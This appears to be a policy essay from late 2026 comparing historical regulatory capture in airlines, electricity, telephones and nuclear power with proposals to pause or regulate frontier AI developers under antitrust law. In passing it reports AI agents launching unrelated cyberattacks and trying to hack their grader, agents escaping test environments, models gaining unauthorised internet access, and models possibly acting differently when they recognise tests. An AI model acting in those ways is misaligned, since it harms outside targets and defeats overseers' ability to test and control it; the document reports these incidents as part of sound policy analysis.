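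The airlines had real troubles. In February 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled their mail contracts after a Senate investigation into how the Post Office had divided up the routes. Army pilots carried the mail for several months, and about a dozen died. Congress then made airlines bid against each other for new contracts. Some bid far below cost because winning a mail route gave them a foothold and they expected the government to raise the payment later. In 1938 Braniff offered to fly the mail between Houston and San Antonio for a tiny fraction of a cent per mile, and lost to Eastern, which offered to carry it for free.

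The public, by contrast, was worried about safety. A 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico and led to a Senate inquiry into the government's safety work. A series of fatal airline crashes followed in the winter of 1936–37. The pilots' union wanted an independent body to investigate accidents, and the Act created one. The union also had an economic reason to support the Act, which made airlines comply with an earlier ruling on pilots' minimum pay.

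These problems explain some parts of the Act much better than others. The crashes justified the safety title, including its independent investigators. Absurd bids for mail contracts were a reason to change how the Post Office bought its flights. Neither problem required the government to refuse a competent airline that wanted to carry passengers or to guarantee existing airlines their routes, and the existing airlines gained most from those provisions.

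The timing also fits Peltzman's prediction that governments protect producers in hard times, since the economy had fallen back into recession in 1937. But airline traffic was growing, so the mail business is a better explanation than a shortage of passengers.

The simple capture theory is right about who lobbied and about prices, but wrong about profits. Airlines competed by adding flights, which kept their profits down. This may only mean that the airlines obtained an imperfect cartel. If the industry had written its own law, it would presumably have wanted the Board to limit flights as well as fares.

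A public-spirited Congress might have passed the same law in 1938 to prevent destructive competition, since nobody knew how the industry would develop. That defence became much weaker once a low-fare airline inside California had survived for years without the Board's protection.

### Telephones and nuclear power

According to Posner, AT&T wanted state regulation because it would end competition. Ten states regulated telephone companies by 1909 and more than forty by 1917. But many customers also wanted a single network, because they disliked paying for two telephones to reach everyone in town. Their interests overlapped less with AT&T's once the network was complete, since customers gained nothing from the company's ban on outside equipment.

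AT&T also tried to get its monopoly back. In 1976 it promoted a bill, known as the Bell Bill, that would have restricted competition in long-distance service and equipment. Well over a hundred members of Congress sponsored it. The bill failed even though AT&T had employees in nearly every district and very few competitors, so lobbying strength was not enough to pass it.

The nuclear monopoly is the hardest case for capture theory to explain, because the 1946 Act barred every company from owning reactors and so protected none of them. The most active outside lobbyists were scientists who had worked on the bomb and wanted civilians rather than the military to control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission may have benefited from the Act, but it couldn't have lobbied for the law that created it.

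After 1954, nuclear companies had enough influence to win a limit on their liability. But the Atomic Energy Commission pushed companies to build reactors at least as hard as they pushed it for favours, because it wanted its own programme to succeed. This is a different problem from regulatory capture, although the two can have similar effects on safety.

### The case against capture theory

Peltzman later recalled that capture theory replaced the public-interest view among many economists for about a decade. Critics have since argued that the theory claims too much. An article in ProMarket, which is published by a University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, lists his most famous sentence, about industries acquiring regulation, as the first example of his overclaiming.

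The historian William Novak objects to the story that naive reformers set up regulators and economists later discovered what had gone wrong. Americans worried about companies corrupting government long before Stigler. Many of the reformers who built the state commissions had watched streetcar and lighting companies bribe city councils, and they designed the commissions partly to prevent that. They wanted expert staff, public hearings and standard accounts. This is a fair correction to accounts that treat Insull as the only person with clear aims. But it concerns the reformers' intentions more than their success, and Jarrell's evidence is about what happened to prices.

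Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people often allege capture on weak evidence, such as that a company liked a rule or profited from it. In their view, someone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry deliberately brought this about.

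The airline regime comes close to meeting this standard. The association lobbied for limits on entry, the Board enforced them, and fares inside California and Texas give a reasonable idea of what passengers would otherwise have paid. The case against the electric companies is weaker. Insull's speeches show what he intended, and Jarrell shows what happened to prices, but economists still disagree about what the right price would have been. The price needed to attract enough investment could well have been higher than prices during a price war.

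The deregulation of the 1970s is the hardest fact to reconcile with the theory that small, well-organized groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Most airlines opposed deregulation, though United eventually supported it, and passengers still won. In 1980, shippers won a similar fight against trucking companies and the Teamsters union.

Public opinion can matter when politicians such as Senator Kennedy see an advantage in taking up an issue and economists have made its costs clear. This explains deregulation better than the airlines' finances do. The airlines may have had less to defend than it seemed, because they had already spent their extra profits on half-empty planes, but trucking firms had paid large sums for each other's licences, which lost most of their value once anyone could get one. Capture theory can still explain why such victories for the public were rare and took decades,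 but it did not predict that several would come within a few years.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation that combined public and private motives. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to cooperate, and politicians could accept help from both while talking only about morality.

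Similarly, in electricity, reformers who wanted honest government and executives who wanted secure investments both favoured state commissions. In aviation, airlines worried about low bids supported the same Act as people alarmed by crashes. The push to remove the Board's controls also came from an unusual coalition of Ralph Nader's consumer movement and free-market economists.

Yandle's account suggests looking at the details of a rule as well as its supporters. Moral campaigners mostly care that a law exists, while companies care much more about what it says. The best evidence of the companies' influence is therefore provisions that help them without serving the stated purpose. For example, neither guaranteed routes for existing airlines nor AT&T's campaign against a plastic cup that attached to telephones improved safety.

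Stigler's own test of capture theory shows that motives can be mixed. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one and so wasn't competing with the trains. The number of stations a truck served had no bearing on how much its weight damaged the road. Across the country, however, limits were looser in states with better roads, as one would expect if officials were trying to prevent damage. Farmers' interests mattered as well, since states with more farm trucks allowed heavier trucks.

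### Judging the four regimes

The economic part of airline regulation was mainly for the airlines. It may have begun as a reasonable response to a crisis, but the Board kept refusing newcomers long after the crisis had passed. The safety part of the same Act served the public.

Electricity regulation probably served both the public and the companies. The companies wanted it and seem to have gained higher prices, at least at first. But they also had good reasons to fear corrupt cities, and commissions could later refuse their requests. The evidence slightly favours capture for the early years, but it doesn't show that customers would have been better off over the following decades with competing companies and city politicians.

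The single telephone network gave customers something they wanted, while the rules against outside equipment mainly protected AT&T. The nuclear monopoly was meant to protect the country, whether or not it did. Later favours to reactor companies had a public purpose too, but the Commission's eagerness to build made it a poor judge of how much help the industry needed.

Whether a rule makes anyone safer depends on what it makes companies do, not on why people supported it. Someone who supports a rule for selfish reasons can still be right about a danger. AT&T profited from its ban on outside equipment, but careless connections really could harm the network. Good intentions don't guarantee safety either. The Atomic Energy Commission had a public mission but still tried to hide a worrying test of emergency cooling.

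A rule can also improve safety while weakening competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's more recent view that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small ones. The bank safety rules of 2010 led many small banks to leave the business. Carpenter and Moss distinguish capture so severe that the public would be better off with no regulation from weaker capture that only reduces the benefit of regulation. Repealing the rule makes sense in the first case, but in the second it would be better to remove the parts that only protect companies.

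Knowing who wanted a rule helps in deciding which evidence to trust. A company that would gain from limits on its competitors has a reason to overstate the danger they pose, and it often has the best technical information, as AT&T did.

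## Who wants to limit competition among AI developers, and by what means?

In 2026 the most prominent request to limit competition among AI developers came from Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models. It wanted frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to be able to agree to slow down without breaking antitrust law. OpenAI liked the idea of slowing down, but the Trump administration opposed an antitrust exemption. By early December none had become law, and Anthropic had begun delaying some of its own work without waiting for its rivals.

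### From a proposed pause to a lawsuit

The dispute grew out of an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. It was written by the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Institute's statement that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Institute thought a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead, so it wanted several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

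In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a public statement on "pacing the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase as the title of an essay in September. Many such employees own shares in their companies, so they aren't neutral, but the worry extended beyond him.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

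Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he asked for government mediation and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

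Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The government's first public reaction was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and that President Trump would set the policy. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.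 Law360 says the companies sought a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, he and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

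Some members of Congress had been more receptive. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in the year senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October. Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December.

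On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which made customers' subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They cite no leaked emails or secret meetings, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

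The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Companies can react to the same danger, or to each other's public statements, without promising each other anything. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better the products would have been without an agreement, which nobody can observe. No ruling had been reported by early December.

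The plaintiffs don't object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would have little chance in court, because the Supreme Court has long protected companies that lobby for laws, even laws that hurt their competitors.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

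Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. A joint pause by AI developers looks like a limit on output, because competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products.

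An example with invented figures shows why developers might need an agreement to slow down and why courts distrust such agreements. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year while they race. If one slows down alone, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. If both slow down, each earns $9 billion. Each might give up $1 billion to reduce the chance of a disaster, but not $6 billion, so neither slows down unless the other does.

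Suppose that slowing down together also saves each developer $3 billion in training costs, while customers keep paying because they have no better alternative. Each developer would then earn $12 billion, and both would want the agreement even if AI were perfectly safe. The contract could be identical either way, so a court would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

The companies couldn't use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies can't decide for themselves that competition in their industry is too dangerous, though Congress can, as it did for airlines in 1938.

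Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with them. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

The risk also depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme and adds the option of a legal requirement.

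| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test also holds back its rivals |
| Developers sign a formal agreement with each other | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| A law makes every developer stop when a model reaches a set level of capability | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

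Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help make a pause reliable, but they would also be good evidence that the companies had an agreement.

### What an exemption would add

Most joint safety work carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. Developers can share what they learn from accidents or develop common tests without promising to hold back a product. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for this than the debate over a waiver suggests. Before they start, they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. They can also work through a standards organisation. A federal law also limits damages for joint research ventures that notify the government, but its purpose was to help companies do research together, not stop it.

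The agencies could also publish general guidance. In March, an article in Lawfare suggested that they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work.

But a letter or guideline only describes how a federal agency intends to act. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the consumers in *Buist* from suing. A statutory exemption could block such lawsuits if Congress wrote it to cover state antitrust law as well. It would also let developers make binding promises to each other and punish those who broke them, which is the part of a joint pause that existing routes protect least.

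Antitrust specialists are mostly unconvinced that safety cooperation among AI developers justifies an exemption from antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a politically mixed panel, and the most common answer was that companies needed guidance but no exemption. One contributor warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The survey was unscientific, and the panel focused more on what antitrust law should do than on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks a disaster is likely within a year or two could accept all of the panel's points about competition and still want the exemption.

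### Old tools, new proposals

Governments in the twentieth century used other tools besides exemptions, and people have proposed versions of those for AI too.

| Tool | Earlier example | Version for AI | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Telephone mergers after 1921 | Agreements on the pace of development | Companies remain rivals but compete less on speed |
| Licensing and testing | Safety certificates for airlines | Mandatory tests, with power to block a release | Small, unless testing is too expensive for newcomers |
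| Public-utility regulation | State electricity commissions | Control of prices and products | Depends on whether it also limits entry |
| Public ownership | Nuclear reactors, 1946–54 | Models that a public body builds and owns | Ends competition or adds a competitor |

The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that developers may be unable to slow down without one. Each may believe that it is more careful than its rivals and should therefore stay ahead. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, but no developer did. The main objection is that companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, customers and launch dates. A narrower law could require a government official to approve each agreement, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines, but the Board's record shows that an official can approve too much.

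Mandatory testing leaves companies free to compete. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models like aircraft. Either a public agency or private testers supervised by the government would test models above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

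David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called this "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China (Fortune, 2026). Queues are a reasonable worry, since the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work grew much faster than its staff in the late 1960s, but they are mainly a reason to hire enough testers. A more serious problem is that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for some of these dangers. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and says that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most important risks.

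Congress already had an AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, before it in August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add safety rules on containing AI systems after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five principles for a law. Three of them, on risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, are ordinary safety regulation. The other two would limit how quickly companies could improve their models, including through a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. A speed limit could hold back a company that had passed every test, so it would limit competition in a way that aircraft certification doesn't. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an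 agreement with each other.

Most supporters of public-utility regulation for AI are legal scholars. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in 2024 that parts of the AI industry resemble networks and utilities, and they recommended rules such as a duty to treat customers equally. Some scholars would also regulate prices. The best argument for regulating early is that a company will be harder to regulate once it has become a monopoly. A model is very expensive to train and cheap to run, so a small lead may grow. Whether AI is a natural monopoly is disputed.

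Price control, though, looks poorly suited to making AI safer. People who want a slowdown worry about how quickly companies build powerful models, not about what they charge. A regulator that set prices to give developers a return on their capital, as electricity commissions do, would reward them for building more data centres.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued for public ownership in an August 2026 article. The strongest argument for it is that a public developer wouldn't have to please investors or beat competitors to market. It could also publish how its models work. Public ownership need not mean a monopoly like the one of 1946. In earlier work with the data scientist Nathan Sanders, Schneier favoured public models that people could use instead of commercial ones. Swiss public institutions released such a model, Apertus, in 2025. But a public model would not slow private developers,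 and might give them another competitor.

A government monopoly could stop the commercial race, but it would give whoever ran the government control of a very powerful technology. Amodei worries that AI could let officials use automated weapons and surveillance to escape democratic control. Public ownership also wouldn't guarantee caution, as the Atomic Energy Commission showed. Amodei has not called for nationalisation, but he wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material that could be used in weapons more than they resemble aeroplanes, and might then need stricter rules.

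### Are the leaders asking for protection?

Critics from different political camps suspect that Anthropic wants protection from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of spreading fears that "conveniently crush his competition". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept that companies could hold safety talks under the right structure.

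Karpf makes a more careful version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, and is willing to suppose the concern is sincere. But Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to go public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, so Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

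Anthropic replies that it is asking for limits on itself. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law that the company supported, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. In November he said that federal law should generally leave states free to adopt stricter rules, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for a federal law that blocked stricter state rules and shielded it from those lawsuits.

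This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small companies with paperwork, but it is weaker on the antitrust waiver, because an agreement to slow down could help the leading developers even if newcomers were exempt. The leaders would spend less on racing each other and would keep their positions. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as removing the main obstacle to slowing down, but an antitrust lawyer would worry that the agreement protects the leaders' commercial advantage.

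Outsiders can't determine the companies' motives, so the details of a proposal are better evidence of its purpose. An antitrust exemption would be of little use to a cartel if it covered only safety tests and pauses, required government approval and expired after a year or two. An exemption that let companies discuss prices or kept newcomers out would be hard to explain as a safety measure.

### Slowing down alone

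A company can also slow down on its own, without permission or an exemption. OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after its agents again escaped from a test environment. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its own research.

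Amodei hopes other companies will copy such steps, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when new employees tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that by racing to stay in front, the company also encourages others to race.

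The direct effect of the delay is probably small. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress, so it can't be precise, but a small number makes sense because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors don't have to stop.

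The estimate leaves out any influence the delay has on other companies, which is the main benefit Amodei claims for setting an example. If every frontier developer had delayed its next big training run by six weeks, the postponement would presumably have been much longer. Without an antitrust exemption, they could do that without legal risk only if each decided separately or if a law required it.

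## Which conditions behind the historical regimes hold for AI?

Most of the conditions that made it practical to limit competition in airlines, electricity or telephones don't hold for AI. Several developers compete closely, some in other countries, and their methods change within months. Nobody can reliably measure how safe their products are. No American agency yet has the staff and legal power to supervise them, though Congress could create one.

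These conditions matter more for some proposals than for others. Regulating AI prices the way commissions regulate electricity prices makes sense only if AI is a natural monopoly. A temporary pause in AI development doesn't require AI to be a natural monopoly, but it might achieve little if foreign developers kept working.

| Condition | Earlier industries | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural monopoly | One set of local wires cost less than two | Training is expensive, but several companies compete closely |
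| Closed national market | Congress could bind every domestic airline and utility | Foreign companies compete, and anyone can download some models |
| Measurable safety | Regulators could count crashes and power cuts | Evaluators doubt that tests would reveal a serious danger |
| Settled technology | Wires and exchanges stayed useful for decades | New methods can overturn the rankings within a year |
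| Capable regulator and a way out | Mixed: the FCC relied on AT&T's expertise, and airline controls lasted 40 years | Outside evaluators need the companies' permission |

### Several close competitors

Local electric wires were the clearest natural monopoly in the earlier cases, while power stations and airlines turned out to support competition. AI resembles the wires in one way, since a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to use. In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in a Brookings working paper that these costs pushed the market towards natural monopoly, as did shortages of talent, data and computing power. In 2024 Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk examined the same question for RAND, a research organisation.

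Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that these early assessments came before cheap Chinese models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps. They also argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, but OpenAI was on course for more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. A market that large can support several companies. A newcomer couldn't count on the same revenue, though, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

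Catching up also costs much less than leading. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, but DeepSeek published its methods, so other companies could copy them. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years and about $44 million in three.

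The leading models performed similarly in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported an independent index on which five models from four companies scored within five points of each other. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost half as much to use as the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

A monopoly could still form. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a developer uses its best private model to build the next one faster, so a small lead keeps growing. This has become more plausible as AI does more of the research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase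 probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic's competitors can use AI in the same way, and their public models have stayed close to Anthropic's.

Goldstein and Salib don't want perfect competition either. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from what they invent. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until others match it. Its developer loses $400 million if the lead lasts three months and gains $200 million if it lasts six. Goldstein and Salib suspect that the current market, with about four leaders and many fast followers, is already near the best balance.

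This argument is about invention rather than safety. Goldstein and Salib sympathise with people who want to slow AI down to prevent a catastrophe, but treat that as a separate question. A developer with secure profits might be more careful because it would have more to lose. But protected airlines spent their extra money on half-empty flights, and the leading AI developers already put all their profits into research, along with a great deal of investors' money, so higher profits could instead speed up the competition to develop AI.

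### Developers that Congress can't bind

Congress could set rules for every airline that flew between American cities and every utility that served them. It has no such power over AI developers abroad. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run and which a government can't recall once people have copies.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one.

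Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't prepare for private questions as easily, so three months probably understates the difference in ability. The leading companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

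Any of these gaps would be a problem for a pause by American developers alone. If they stopped for six months while a competitor three months behind kept improving at its usual speed, the competitor would catch up halfway through and finish three months ahead. At half speed, it would catch up just as the pause ended.

The competitor might well slow down, because followers learn from leaders. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. A pause by the leaders would cut off some of this help, but nobody knows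 how much it would slow the followers.

Governments could extend their reach by controlling hardware. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as the lead in lithography for making the most advanced chips. That lithography depends on huge investment and practical know-how that are hard to copy. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and it could tighten those limits or offer to relax them in return for a treaty.

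Chip controls become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a developer with an eighth of the leaders' computing power could match today's best model in about two years. A treaty could bind foreign developers directly, but each government would need a way to check that the others were complying.

Some critics think people exaggerate the danger of falling behind. Arbel and Tokson argue that the "AI race" has no finish line and that any lead will be brief. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country gains little by giving up safety rules for speed, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI to electricity and cars, which every developed country now has,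 regardless of which country had them first.

The main exception would be an AI that improved itself so quickly that a few months' lead became permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because chips and electricity would still limit progress. The acceleration METR found makes the possibility harder to dismiss, although doubling the speed of progress is far from enough to make a lead permanent. As Astral Codex Ten points out, such a system would also leave its makers no time to fix mistakes, so rushing would be most dangerous in that case.

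These arguments are a good answer to the fear that a country will lose influence by slowing down, but they don't solve the enforcement problem. If a certain kind of AI is dangerous no matter who builds it, an American pause only delays the danger until a foreign developer builds that AI, and the delay helps only if people use it to prepare.

### Safety that is hard to measure

Regulators could count plane crashes and power cuts, and economists could compare the numbers before and after a change in the law. Reactor meltdowns, however, were too rare to show whether competition had changed the risk. The worst AI disasters people fear have never happened, so evaluators have to look for warning signs in tests and in records of how models behave.

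In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

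Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar doubts. The models might have hidden abilities, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model misbehaved in 2 percent of real tasks but never in tests it recognised, and it recognised nine out of ten, evaluators running 1,000 tests would see about two failures instead of 20 and underestimate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of ten.

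Even counting actual incidents is difficult. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a fourth case. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

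That thorough search shows that a company can count some kinds of failure. But Anthropic chose to do it and held all the records, whereas an airline can't keep a crash secret, and outside investigators examine the wreckage.

Poor measurement would be a particular problem for a law that made developers stop at a set level of capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If that threshold were a legal limit, a disagreement like this could end up in court while the developer kept working. Computing power is easier to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount.

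### Protecting today's leaders

Electricity commissions could supervise the same kind of wires for decades. In nuclear power, early government choices helped one reactor design dominate before anyone knew whether it was the best. AI is in a similar position to nuclear power in the 1950s, but its methods change much faster.

Goldstein and Salib recall that in 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and computers. When Congress protected the existing airlines in 1938, it required new ones to get permission from a regulator, and the Civil Aeronautics Board never gave it to a new trunk airline. If Congress had protected the leading AI developers in the same way in 2017, Anthropic would have needed a regulator's permission to enter the market in 2021.

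Training methods have changed too. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more text. Since then, the most important method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib say that regulating developers like utilities "would be a disaster", because even leading experts disagree about what will work next. They think the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

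The speed of change favours rules that leave the market open to newcomers. It doesn't show that governments should do nothing, since it is also the reason many people want to slow AI down. A speed limit that applied to every developer would delay a better method but still let any of them try it. An exclusive franchise would allow only the protected companies to try new methods, and if their approach to safety turned out to be wrong, there might be nobody left to try another.

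### Who would supervise, and when would it end?

A regulator has to be able to check what companies tell it, which the FCC could rarely do while it relied on AT&T for technical information.

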